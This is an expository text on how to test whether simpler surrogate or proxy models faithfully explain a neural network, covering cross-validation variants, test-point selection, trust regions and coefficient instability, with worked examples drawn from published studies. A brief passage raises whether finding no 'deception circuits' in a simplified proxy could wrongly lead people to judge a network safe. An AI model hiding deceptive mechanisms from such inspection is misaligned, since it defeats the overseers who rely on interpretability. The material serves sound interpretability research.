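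Wang and Shan warn that an engineer may accept an inaccurate surrogate because it is insensitive to the removal of a data point, which can happen when the points are clustered or correlated. The perfect score for *g*(*x*) = *x* is an example. An engineer may also reject an accurate surrogate because it is sensitive to such a removal, as with the five-point ReLU line. They conclude that extra validation points are essential.

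Leave-one-out error estimates the error at new inputs when the measured points are independent draws from the region the claim covers, so "theoretically inappropriate" is too strong as a general verdict. The objection is much stronger when the points were chosen by design. In *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025) note that statisticians have warned against cross-validation for small traditional designs because of their structure.

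Other engineers have been more favourable. *Computationally inexpensive metamodel assessment strategies* tested how many points to leave out at a time, using two sets of problems. It recommends leaving out one point for low-order polynomials and for radial basis functions, which sum terms that depend on distance from chosen centres. For Gaussian processes fitted to *N* points, it recommends leaving out 0.1*N* or √*N*, both of which equal ten when *N* is 100.

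Leaving out more points doesn't by itself solve the problem of duplicates. If the ten queries to the ReLU network form five pairs and an analyst leaves out two queries at random, the chance of removing a matching pair is only one in nine. No choice of points to leave out can test for network behaviour that is absent from the data.

### Simplified transformers that matched only on familiar data

The examples so far use networks with one or two units. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They didn't use leave-one-out, and their proxies were simplified versions of the networks rather than separate models such as lines or trees. But they compared each proxy with its original on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a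 comparison that a leave-one-out error omits.

The networks learned to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets. The brackets came in 20 types and could be nested up to ten deep. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer, and trained on 200,000 strings. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Friedman and colleagues scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions away from the opening brackets they match.

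They prepared several test sets of 20,000 strings each:

- **Seen structures:** new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but with different bracket types.
- **Unseen structures:** strings with new patterns, split into short and long ones.
- **Unseen depths:** strings with deeper nesting than in training.

The original networks were perfect on familiar data and almost perfect on unseen structures. On unseen depths, they were right about 75% of the time.

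Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. An attention head selects which earlier positions to use by comparing a vector called a query with vectors called keys. In these networks, both kinds of vector had 32 dimensions. The researchers used singular value decomposition on 1,000 training strings to find the directions in which keys and queries varied most, and discarded the rest. Researchers often look at such reduced vectors to work out what a network is doing.

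With four dimensions, the proxy made the same prediction as the original network on nearly 100% of the cases with seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions deviated considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors caused the same kind of gap. Predictions based on these proxies would have underestimated how well the network handles new strings.

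Another simplification had the opposite effect, making the network look more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the position it favoured most. This proxy matched the original on every test set except the one with unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. Matching the original on several sets of unfamiliar data therefore didn't guarantee a match on another.

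The errors suggest that the gap arose because the simplified vectors lost detail. The original network encodes how deeply nested each bracket is, but the simplified vectors kept coarser information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was enough for most familiar strings. In an eight-dimensional version, the proxy made mistakes like the original's at familiar depths but failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. The simplification discarded directions that looked unimportant because they varied little in the training strings. Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification might reduce the gap in some cases, but that a feature can matter for new inputs and still be weak in the vectors.

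They repeated the test on larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplifying one head at a time preserved more of the original's predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. Simplifying it to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no discernible gap on Java with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

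The proxies in these experiments kept the rest of the network intact, so they had a better chance of matching it outside familiar data than a separately fitted line or tree would. The seen-structure test used fresh strings, so refitting or reusing data can't explain its result. A separate test set drawn from familiar data missed the same errors that leave-one-out would have missed. However, the networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

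### Later evidence from networks and their proxies

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe networks that come close to the indistinguishable pair in the basic argument. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could answer correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting.

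All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. Some networks accepted nearly all of these, as a counting rule would, and others rejected most of them, as a nesting rule would. A small group judged them by the first bracket alone. These networks couldn't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples there wrong. Networks with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting, depending on their settings and random starting values.

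Suppose someone explained one of these networks with the surrogate "yes if the two counts are equal". It would agree with any of the 270 networks on at least 99% of familiar strings. Leaving out one string at a time would not change the rule, so the leave-one-out error would be close to zero for all of them. But if a network had learned nesting, the surrogate would disagree with it on almost every string in the unfamiliar set.

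In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as combinations of a few learned features. In a small network, a fixed autoencoder's reconstruction error grew steadily as they moved the inputs away from the data used to fit it. They also tested the language model GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to induce false statements. Replacing one layer's activity with a fixed transcoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047. Realigning the transcoder using activity from these prompts reduced the change to 0.001, so most of the error came from the mismatch between the old data and the new.

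The shift in the data damaged one explanation much more than the other. The test measured how much each model's predictions depend on the features that the transcoder ranks highest. On financial filings, this measure rose only from 0.975 to 0.981 after realignment for GPT-2, but from 0.725 to 0.988 for the larger Pythia-1.4B. The fit to the old data doesn't show how much a shift will damage an explanation.

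*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, still treats the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem. It asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a proxy can conclude that the network itself is safe.

Agreement sometimes extends well beyond the fitted data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder fitted only to a language model's activity on text also worked on its activity on images, which the researchers call dramatically different from the fitting data. They learned this by testing the autoencoder on images, and they caution against inferring too much from the result.

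## Testing the surrogate away from the measured points

Some tests of a surrogate away from its measured points need only more computation. They can show how quickly the surrogate gets worse with distance and how much of the region it is claimed to cover is untested. To find out what the network does in the untested part, someone has to query the network there.

### Leaving out whole clusters

Leaving out a whole cluster of similar inputs, such as all the rewordings of one prompt, tests the surrogate farther from the remaining points than leaving out single points does. If the data have no obvious clusters, an algorithm can find some. *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (2019) describes grouping nearby points, for example with *k*-means clustering, and then holding out each group in turn. *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* (2024) gives a theoretical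 justification for leaving out whole clusters when choosing how much a regression should smooth the data.

Suppose someone queries the ReLU network at nine points in three clusters, around −2, 1 and 2, with the points in each cluster 0.1 apart. The least-squares line is roughly 0.85 + 0.46*x*.

| Test | Average distance to the nearest fitted point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one point | 0.10 | 0.88 |
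| Leave out one cluster | 1.57 | −1.34 |
| New inputs spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Leaving out single points underestimates the line's error on new inputs, because new inputs are typically farther from the fitted points than a single left-out point is. Leaving out whole clusters overestimates the error, because new inputs are typically nearer to the fitted points than a left-out cluster is, as the distances in the table show. For example, without the left-hand cluster, the other six points all lie on the line *g*(*x*) = *x*, so the refit predicts about −2 where the network gives 0. This error shows the risk of extrapolating from the right-hand clusters, but the reported line doesn't have to extrapolate that far.

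### Matching the distances

Environmental scientists face the same problem when they map a continent from field sites in a few accessible places. They often test the map by holding out whole areas, but *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) cites evidence that this can underestimate the map's accuracy.

Nearest-neighbour distance matching tries to avoid both errors. It compares the distances from inputs in the region of claim to their nearest measured points with the distances from left-out points to the nearest points still in the fit. The leave-one-out version drops some of a point's neighbours along with it, choosing how many so that the two sets of distances have similar distributions. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, propose a faster version with *k* folds:

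1. Check whether the measured points are more clustered than the region requires. If they aren't, use ordinary random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the points into clusters in many different ways, and merge each set of clusters into *k* folds.
3. Keep the folds whose distances best match those in the region.

With 4,000 strongly clustered points, this cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

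They tested distance matching on simulated maps of the Iberian Peninsula, where they knew the true value everywhere. Random ten-fold validation was reliable for randomly placed sites but too optimistic for clustered ones, and leaving out areas usually overestimated the error. Distance matching gave reasonably reliable estimates for every layout. Its estimates of accuracy were worse when the distances matched poorly, and the quality of the match explained at least 60% of the variation in how far off they were. In a second simulation covering Europe, it explained only 28%, and distance matching was too optimistic when the sites were strongly clustered.

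The choice of test can also change which model looks best. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) maps plant species in South America from clustered surveys. With 11 predictors, the model had an R² of 0.71 under random validation and 0.47 under distance matching. Using distance matching to select predictors reduced them to 5 and raised the R² under distance matching to 0.52. The R² under random validation stayed at 0.71, so that test gave no reason to drop the other six predictors. In a surrogate explanation, those six could be features that a reader would wrongly take to matter throughout the region.

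Distance matching can only reproduce distances that occur between measured points. In the earlier example with five points between 0.5 and 1.5, no two measurements are more than 1 apart, but *x* = −2 is 2.5 from the nearest one. Adapting the geographical version to a surrogate also requires measuring distance between inputs. For two masked versions of a prompt, this could be the number of words masked in only one of them.

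### Mapping the distance to the nearest measurement

An analyst can also leave the error estimate alone and mark out where it applies. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call this part of the input space the "area of applicability". For each new input *x*, they find the distance to the nearest measured point and divide it by the average distance between pairs of measured points:

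$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{\min_i d(x,x_i)}{\bar d}$$

The dissimilarity index is calculated for the measured points as well as for new inputs. For a measured point, only neighbours from other folds count, so the values reflect the distances over which cross-validation tested the model. An input lies outside the area of applicability if its index exceeds the 95th percentile of those values. According to *waywiser* (2023), the published version of the method uses a different cut-off, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

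In the five-point example, neighbouring points are 0.25 apart and the average pair is 0.5 apart, so every measured point has an index of 0.5. The area of applicability runs from 0.25 to 1.75, which is 37.5% of the interval from −2 to 2. Within this area, the surrogate is exact, as the perfect leave-one-out score indicates. The map can't show that the surrogate is also exact between 0 and 0.25 but wrong below 0, because it uses no outputs from either region.

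Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile using 972 simulated mapping tasks, in which the average error inside the area almost equalled the cross-validation error. In one task, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The simulated outputs were exact functions of the predictors, as a deterministic network's outputs are, so the results are encouraging for surrogates. However, all the models were random forests. A straight-line surrogate can be badly wrong close to a measured point because it has the wrong shape, and a distance check won't detect that.

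They also simulated 500 measurements clustered around 50 places. Random validation gave an error of 0.021, and leaving out clusters gave 0.039. Each method had its own area of applicability, where the true errors were 0.024 and 0.043 respectively. Both estimates were therefore about right, but the lower one applied to a much smaller area.

Meyer and Pebesma weight each input feature in the distance by its importance in the fitted model, which worked better in their example than equal weights. But if a feature had no effect at the measured points, the surrogate gives it little or no importance, so the distance ignores changes in it, even though the network may start to use that feature elsewhere. For checking a surrogate, it is safer to scale the features equally, or to set their weights from knowledge that doesn't come from the surrogate.

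### Reweighting the held-out errors

If the measurements cover the whole region but in the wrong proportions, reweighting can correct the leave-one-out error. With *p* and *q* again standing for the distributions of inputs in the region of claim and of the measured points, the corrected error is

$$E_{\text{region}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,r_i^2$$

where $r_i$ is the held-out residual. A kind of input that is twice as common in the region as in the sample counts double. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) presents this as the remedy for the bias of ordinary leave-one-out when the two distributions differ. With the correct ratios, the bias disappears as the sample grows, according to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), which credits the method to Sugiyama and colleagues.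 A score also needs the variance of the outputs in its denominator reweighted in the same way.

Suppose half the prompts in the region are long, but an analyst measured 27 short prompts and only 3 long ones. The squared held-out residuals average 0.01 for the short prompts and 0.09 for the long ones. The ordinary leave-one-out error is 0.018, but reweighting so that each group counts for half raises it to 0.050. The ordinary figure therefore greatly understates the surrogate's error over the region. However, half of the corrected estimate's weight now rests on three prompts, so the formula for the effective number of points gives 10.8 instead of 30.

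With less overlap, the estimate becomes erratic. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) reports that the ratio can have a very large variance where measured points are very unlikely to fall. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that the estimate can be skewed in small samples. If long prompts make up 2% of the sampling distribution, 55% of samples of 30 contain none, and the estimate leaves them out. In the other samples, each long prompt gets a weight of 25. The estimate is therefore too low in most samples and much too high in a few.

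Reweighting can't help when there is no overlap. The residuals at the five held-out points between 0.5 and 1.5 are all zero, so every choice of weights gives an error of zero.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, point out that the tests must overlap with the predictions in distance to the nearest fitted point as well as in the inputs themselves. A held-out error measured 0.1 from the nearest fitted point is poor evidence about predictions made 0.5 away. They therefore drop each test point together with all its neighbours inside a randomly chosen radius, which produces tests at many distances. They sort these tests into classes by distance and by each predictor, and weight them so that each class has the same share as in the region. This avoids estimating a ratio of densities, which is unstable when there are many inputs.

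In their simulations, weighting substantially reduced or nearly eliminated the bias of standard cross-validation, as long as the tests covered the region well enough. The correction can raise or lower the error estimate. When they mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, standard cross-validation overestimated the error.

### Fresh points in the gaps

New queries can test the surrogate at inputs unlike any of the measured ones. When only a few queries are possible, it makes sense to place them far from existing measurements. One method repeatedly picks the input farthest from all earlier points and from the edge of the region. Starting from the five measurements between 0.5 and 1.5, it first picks *x* = −1.35. The surrogate gives −1.35 there and the network gives 0, so one query is enough to reveal the failure.

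Fekhari and colleagues compared this method, called fully sequential space-filling, with two others that also add points one at a time. The support points method chooses points that are close to typical inputs in the region but far from one another. Kernel herding adds each new point where the existing points most under-represent the region. All three methods take the existing measurements into account, so they tend to fill the gaps.

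The surrogates were Gaussian processes fitted to three test functions:

| Test function | Inputs | Region of claim | Measured points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial terms, an exponential and a central bump | 2 | Uniform on a square | 5, 15 or 30 |
| A sine and a cosine of one input, plus a small product term | 2 | Normal distribution | 8, 15 or 30 |
| A product of eight terms, each with an absolute value | 8 | Uniform on a cube | 15, 30 or 100 |

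For each function, Fekhari and colleagues chose the three sizes to give a poor surrogate (a true score of 0.6 to 0.8), a reasonably good one (0.8 to 0.9) and a very good one (above 0.9). They calculated the true scores from a million random inputs and tried test sets of 4 to 50 points.

On the first function, the leave-one-out score was below 0.3 with both 5 and 15 measured points. Someone relying on it would have rejected a reasonably good surrogate. The score was again low because deleting a point from a space-filling design leaves a gap.

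Test sets chosen by support points and kernel herding generally came close to the true score with fewer queries than those chosen by the space-filling method, especially for the better surrogates. Kernel herding's estimates were too pessimistic at first but improved as it added points. Estimates from support points tended to be too optimistic, possibly because the points lie at middling distances from the measurements and not at the farthest ones. On the second function, however, kernel herding did badly for the very good surrogate, though the methods otherwise did surprisingly well.

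Test points in the middle of gaps tend to have larger errors than the region as a whole, so a plain average of their squared errors can be too high. Fekhari and colleagues correct this with weights. They treat the surrogate's error *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*) as a random function whose likely size depends on the distance to the measured points. For test points $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the weights are

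$$w=S^{-1}b,\qquad S_{jk}=\mathbb E\left[e(t_j)^2e(t_k)^2\right],\qquad b_j=\int \mathbb E\left[e(t_j)^2e(x)^2\right]p(x)\,dx$$

These weights minimise the expected squared difference between the weighted sum of squared errors and the true error over the region. They don't have to add up to 1. For example, suppose the error between two measured points behaves like a random walk that starts and ends at zero, and the only test point is halfway between them. The expected squared error there is 1.5 times the average over the gap, so a weight of 0.67 would remove the bias. The formula gives a smaller weight, 0.44, because a single squared error is also a noisy estimate.

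Weighting brought the estimates closer to the true scores for all three functions. It helped kernel herding and the space-filling method most, and barely changed the results for support points. Fekhari and colleagues also mention earlier results in which the weights mattered much more than the exact choice of test points, as long as the points filled the gaps.

The last test used 1,000 existing runs of a simulated nuclear reactor accident, which took about twenty minutes each. The inputs were independent random draws, and the surrogates were polynomials in the ten most influential inputs. The weighted score was close to both the leave-one-out score and the median score from random splits. Leave-one-out gave a plausible answer for this large random sample, after failing badly on a small designed one. Nobody knows the true score for the reactor, so this case shows only that the methods agree.

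### How many queries find a bad region

Random draws can easily miss a small part of the region where the surrogate fails, as the earlier miss probabilities showed. If that part fills a fraction *s* of the volume, the number of uniform queries *Q* that will hit it at least once with 95% probability is

$$Q\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}\approx\frac{3}{s}$$

For a 95% chance that at least one uniformly random query lands in the bad part, we need 299 queries if that part fills 1% of the volume and 2,995 if it fills 0.1%. If 299 such queries find no failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the surrogate fails in less than 1% of the volume, but not that it never fails.

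The region where a surrogate fails can shrink quickly as a share of the input space as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the surrogate fails only when every input is in the upper half of its range. With one input, the failure region is half the space. With ten inputs, it is about 0.1%, and a tester needs 3,067 random queries. With twenty, the tester needs about 3.1 million. A tester who suspects a particular combination does better to query it directly than to rely on random draws.

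### The largest box in which the surrogate holds

A tester can also ask how far from the explained input the surrogate stays accurate, instead of fixing a region and looking for failures. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box, centred on that input, in which fidelity never falls below a threshold. They define fidelity at a point as 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|, so a threshold of 0.75 allows an error of up to 0.25 anywhere in the box.

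With a tolerance of 0.25, the surrogate *g*(*x*) = *x* for the ReLU network holds down to *x* = −0.25. If the explained input is *x* = 1, the largest box around it extends 1.25 in each direction.

A computer doesn't know this in advance, so it searches:

1. Query random points in a starting box. If any of them breaks the tolerance, try a smaller box.
2. If none does, double the box and query only the new outer part.
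3. Once some box has failed, try a width halfway between the largest that passed and the smallest that failed.
4. After a fixed number of boxes, report the largest that passed.

For the ReLU example, a box of half-width 1 passes and a box of half-width 2 fails. The search then tries 1.5, which fails, and 1.25, which passes. Each later box is slightly too wide, and the surrogate breaks the tolerance in half of the box's new outer part, so even a few queries there will probably reveal the failure. Queries spread over the whole box would mostly have landed where the surrogate had already passed.

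Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the queries. The simplest draws them uniformly. Another picks random centres and samples around each, using more centres and fewer samples per centre with each round. The adaptive method also starts from random centres, but repeatedly keeps the half where nearby fidelity is lowest and samples more around those. This should help when fidelity declines gradually towards a low-fidelity region, but much less when that region is small and the surrogate is accurate right up to its edge.

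For uniform queries, their bound uses nearly the same arithmetic as before. Let *m* be the true lowest fidelity in the part of the box being searched, and $\hat m$ the lowest that *Q* queries find. Then

$$P(\hat m-m\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-e^{-Qs}$$

where *s* is the share of that volume in which fidelity is within ε of the lowest value. The bound holds for any black box, but *s* is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities of the queried points. This is the weak point in practice, because a small pocket of failures that no query hit will be missing from the estimate too.

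**A starting radius without queries.** If the network's output can't change faster than *L* times the distance moved, part of the box is certain before any search. Such a network is called Lipschitz, with constant *L*. Suppose the surrogate is linear with slopes α and exactly right at the explained input $x_0$. Moving from $x_0$ to *x* changes the surrogate's output by at most ‖α‖ times the distance and the network's by at most *L* times the distance. The error therefore stays within a tolerance τ whenever

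$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\frac{\tau}{\lVert\alpha\rVert+L}$$

In the ReLU example, this radius is 0.25/(1 + 1) = 0.125, a tenth of the true radius of 1.25. It is smaller because the guarantee has to allow for the outputs of the network and the surrogate changing in opposite directions, although here they change together for positive inputs. Queries alone also can't establish the constant *L*, since a finite number of outputs can't rule out a steep change between the queried points.

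Dhurandhar and colleagues used a function that, near the explained input, adds up its *d* inputs, and a surrogate with slopes of 0.75 instead of 1. At a tolerance of 0.25, the correct half-width is 1/*d*. With ten inputs, the correct value is 0.10. The three methods gave average half-widths between 0.04 and 0.14 with ten queries per box, and between 0.10 and 0.12 with 10,000. The larger errors are understandable because the surrogate fails only near two opposite corners of the box. In a box twice the correct width, the surrogate's error exceeds the tolerance in only 0.5% of the volume, and ten uniform queries would miss that part 95% of the time.

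The methods were also fast. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 queries per box, uniform sampling took 0.6 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the task took 289 seconds. Both found roughly the right width.

They then measured the boxes for LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers and models of tabular data. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory. LIME's boxes were usually much larger, but this doesn't make LIME better in general, because SHAP typically matches the black-box model exactly at the explained input and LIME may not. For one person in a dataset of credit applications, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 at the explained input and stayed above 0.75 over a wider box than SHAP. For another person, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at the explained input, so only SHAP had a valid box.

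A large box also lets people reuse an explanation. On the credit data, reusing LIME explanations inside their boxes saved about 80% of the queries. New explanations for inputs inside a box shared an average of 85% of their five most important features with the original, compared with 77% for inputs outside. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the black-box model behaves somewhat more similarly on inputs within a box.

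### When the auditor can't choose the inputs

These query tests work only if the tester can pick the inputs. An outside auditor may have only a sample of past decisions with their explanations, such as the letters a lender sent to applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that checking explanations from such a sample can take an enormous amount of data.

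In their setting, every explanation consists of a local region and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the black box in that region. The local error is the share of data in the region on which the classifier and the black box disagree. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the explanations have a local error above some limit. How hard this is to determine depends on λ, the smallest probability that a random data point falls into an explanation's region.

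To check one explanation, the auditor needs several data points inside its region, and on average only one in 1/λ random points lands in a region of mass λ. Combining evidence from many regions does not solve this problem in general, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which a few points per region give no information about the answer. They show that for any auditing method, some classifier and set of explanations will make it fail at least a third of the time unless the amount of data is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also give a method for which about that much data is enough. The lower bound describes the worst case, so some explanations with small regions may be easier to audit.

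Local regions can be extremely small even for simple classifiers. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, and the black box puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is valid inside a ball. A large ball contains too much of the curved class boundary for a flat boundary to match, but a ball small enough to avoid this contains almost no data. They prove that the explanation has either a local error of at least 1/6 or a region of mass at most $3^{1-d}$, which is less than one in a billion in 20 dimensions.

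This bound doesn't apply to an auditor who can query the network inside the region, because they don't have to wait for random data to land there. If an explanation has a local error of 1/6, 17 queries from its region will reveal at least one disagreement with 95% probability, however small λ is. The queries have to follow the data distribution within the region, because the network might behave differently on unrealistic inputs nearby. The auditor also has to know where the region is, which LIME and gradient-based explanations usually leave implicit.

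## What matching outputs does not show

Even if a surrogate passes all of these tests and its outputs match the network's throughout the region of claim, this doesn't show which inputs the network relies on, why the network is accurate, or how it computes its answers.

### Coefficients that are not unique

A hypothetical network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are almost always equal, such as two records of the same person's income. It ignores *x*₂ and returns *x*₁ when *x*₁ is positive and 0.8*x*₁ when *x*₁ is negative. Someone measures its output at nine evenly spaced values of *x*₁ from −2 to 2. *x*₂ is 0.01 lower than *x*₁ at *x*₁ = −1.5, −1 and 1, and 0.01 higher at the other six points.

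A line fitted to *x*₁ alone has a weight of 0.90 and a leave-one-out score of 0.994. A line fitted to *x*₂ alone has the same weight and score, although the network never uses *x*₂. A least-squares fit to both inputs has weights of 1.4 on *x*₁ and −0.5 on *x*₂, and a score of 0.992. The leave-one-out scores therefore give almost no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

Refitting on resampled points shows the problem. A bootstrap sample draws nine points at random, with replacement, from the original nine, so some points appear more than once and others are left out. These are the weights fitted to five such samples.

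| Fit | Weight of *x*₁ | Weight of *x*₂ | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine points | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| Resample 1 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.88 |
| Resample 2 | 3.2 | −2.3 | 0.94 |
| Resample 3 | 6.3 | −5.3 | 0.94 |
| Resample 4 | 4.0 | −3.1 | 0.93 |
| Resample 5 | −3.0 | 3.9 | 0.90 |

All six surrogates reproduce more than 99% of the output variance at the nine points. The sum of the weights is stable because it describes the effect of raising both inputs together, which the measurements show well. The individual weights depend on the tiny differences between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which least squares uses to fit a little of the network's bend at zero. If the network were exactly linear and its outputs had no noise, least squares would recover the right weights however small those differences were.

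A penalty can hide the instability without removing its cause. Ridge regression with λ = 1, LIME's default, gives each input a weight between 0.42 and 0.45 in all five resamples. These stable weights wrongly imply that the network uses both inputs equally. A single query at a point where the inputs differ is more informative. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the network gives 1, the line in *x*₁ gives 1.01 and the line in *x*₂ gives 0.11. If such inputs never occur in the region of claim, both lines have excellent fidelity there, and the justified explanation is that the output rises by about 0.9 when both inputs rise by 1.

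Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, show how quickly the problem grows with correlation. They take a black box that adds two standardised inputs, so a linear surrogate matches it perfectly. If the inputs have correlation ρ, an error of δ in the estimated covariances, positive for one input and negative for the other, moves the two weights in opposite directions by

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\rho}$$

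At ρ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 is enough to change the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.

They also refitted linear surrogates of random forests on 50 bootstrap samples per run. For California house prices, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.78, but its coefficients moved by an average of 65% of their overall size. For noise from aircraft wings, fidelity was lower, at 0.63, but the coefficients moved by only 8%. A surrogate with higher fidelity can therefore have less stable coefficients, so it makes sense to report both measures.

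In a related result, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can at once reflect each trained network, stay the same across retrainings and put every feature in order. They recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting ties. When the data can't determine a surrogate's separate weights, it also makes sense to report a tie or one combined weight.

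Correlated features led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight even when the model included age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model could then give race a weight because race helps it approximate a curve in age, much as *x*₂ helped to approximate the bend above. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can still be valuable, for example by showing whether COMPAS gives one group higher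 scores on average, whatever inputs it uses.

### What makes the network accurate

Eshbaugh examined whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures the reason for using the network. In the insurance example, the surrogate had 92% fidelity to the network but predicted the real costs less well than a line fitted directly to them. Its R² on those costs was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the line and 0.87 for the network.

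The surrogate is less accurate than the network partly because a line can't represent the network's nonlinear behaviour. This doesn't explain why it is also less accurate than another line. The surrogate copies the network's mistakes along with its successes, and some mistakes follow a linear trend. If least squares produced both lines and they are scored on the data used to fit them, the gap between them is exactly the size of that trend:

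$$R^2_{\text{direct}}-R^2_{\text{surrogate}}=\frac{\text{mean square of the linear part of } f-y}{\text{variance of } y}$$

where *y* is the real cost. The gap here is 0.11, while all of the network's errors together amount to only 0.13 of the variance. Taken literally, a simple linear correction would remove most of the network's error, which seems unlikely for a reasonably trained network. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the training and test data, or from the way the surrogate was fitted.

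For the California house prices, where the network trained on the middle 80% of incomes, Eshbaugh also measured how well the network and its surrogate predicted the real prices. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Income range | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

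The fidelity scores did not show which model predicted prices better. Fidelity was almost the same in the middle of the income range and at the top, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. The network probably extrapolated badly to high incomes, where a straight line produced smaller errors. At the bottom, fidelity was far lower than in the middle, but the surrogate's accuracy was closer to the network's.

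The natural reply is that a surrogate is supposed to explain the network. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez distinguishes a scientist's toy model, which is about some phenomenon in the world, from a surrogate, which is about another model. Eshbaugh's results therefore limit what people can use a surrogate for but do not affect its fidelity to the network.

This limit matters most to someone who wants to know why the network beats a simpler model. On the insurance data, the network accounted for 9 percentage points more of the variance in costs than the direct line did. The surrogate, with 92% fidelity, missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. That 8% could contain the network's whole advantage over the direct line, which is what justified building the network.

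### Equal outputs from different processes

Two small networks can compute |*x*| for every possible input and still work differently. One adds max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), using a ReLU unit for each. The other doubles max(0, *x*) and subtracts *x*, using a single ReLU unit and a direct connection from input to output. Leave-one-out error, fresh queries and certified boxes can't distinguish them because their outputs are identical. But if we remove the max(0, *x*) unit from each, the first network outputs 0 for positive inputs and the second outputs −*x*. A surrogate fitted to the outputs therefore can't predict the effect of changing the network's internals.

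Trained networks can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network. They replaced the units' activity with activity from another input and checked whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

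Models with matching outputs can still differ in ways that matter later. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compares decision-making policies that depend on different features but were formally verified to behave identically in one environment. Their behaviour diverged once the environment changed.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) studies open language models as surrogates for closed ones. Researchers can only query a closed model, so they often inspect an open one and hope that the findings apply to both. They don't fit the open model to the closed one's outputs, but they make the same inference from similar outputs to similar reasons.

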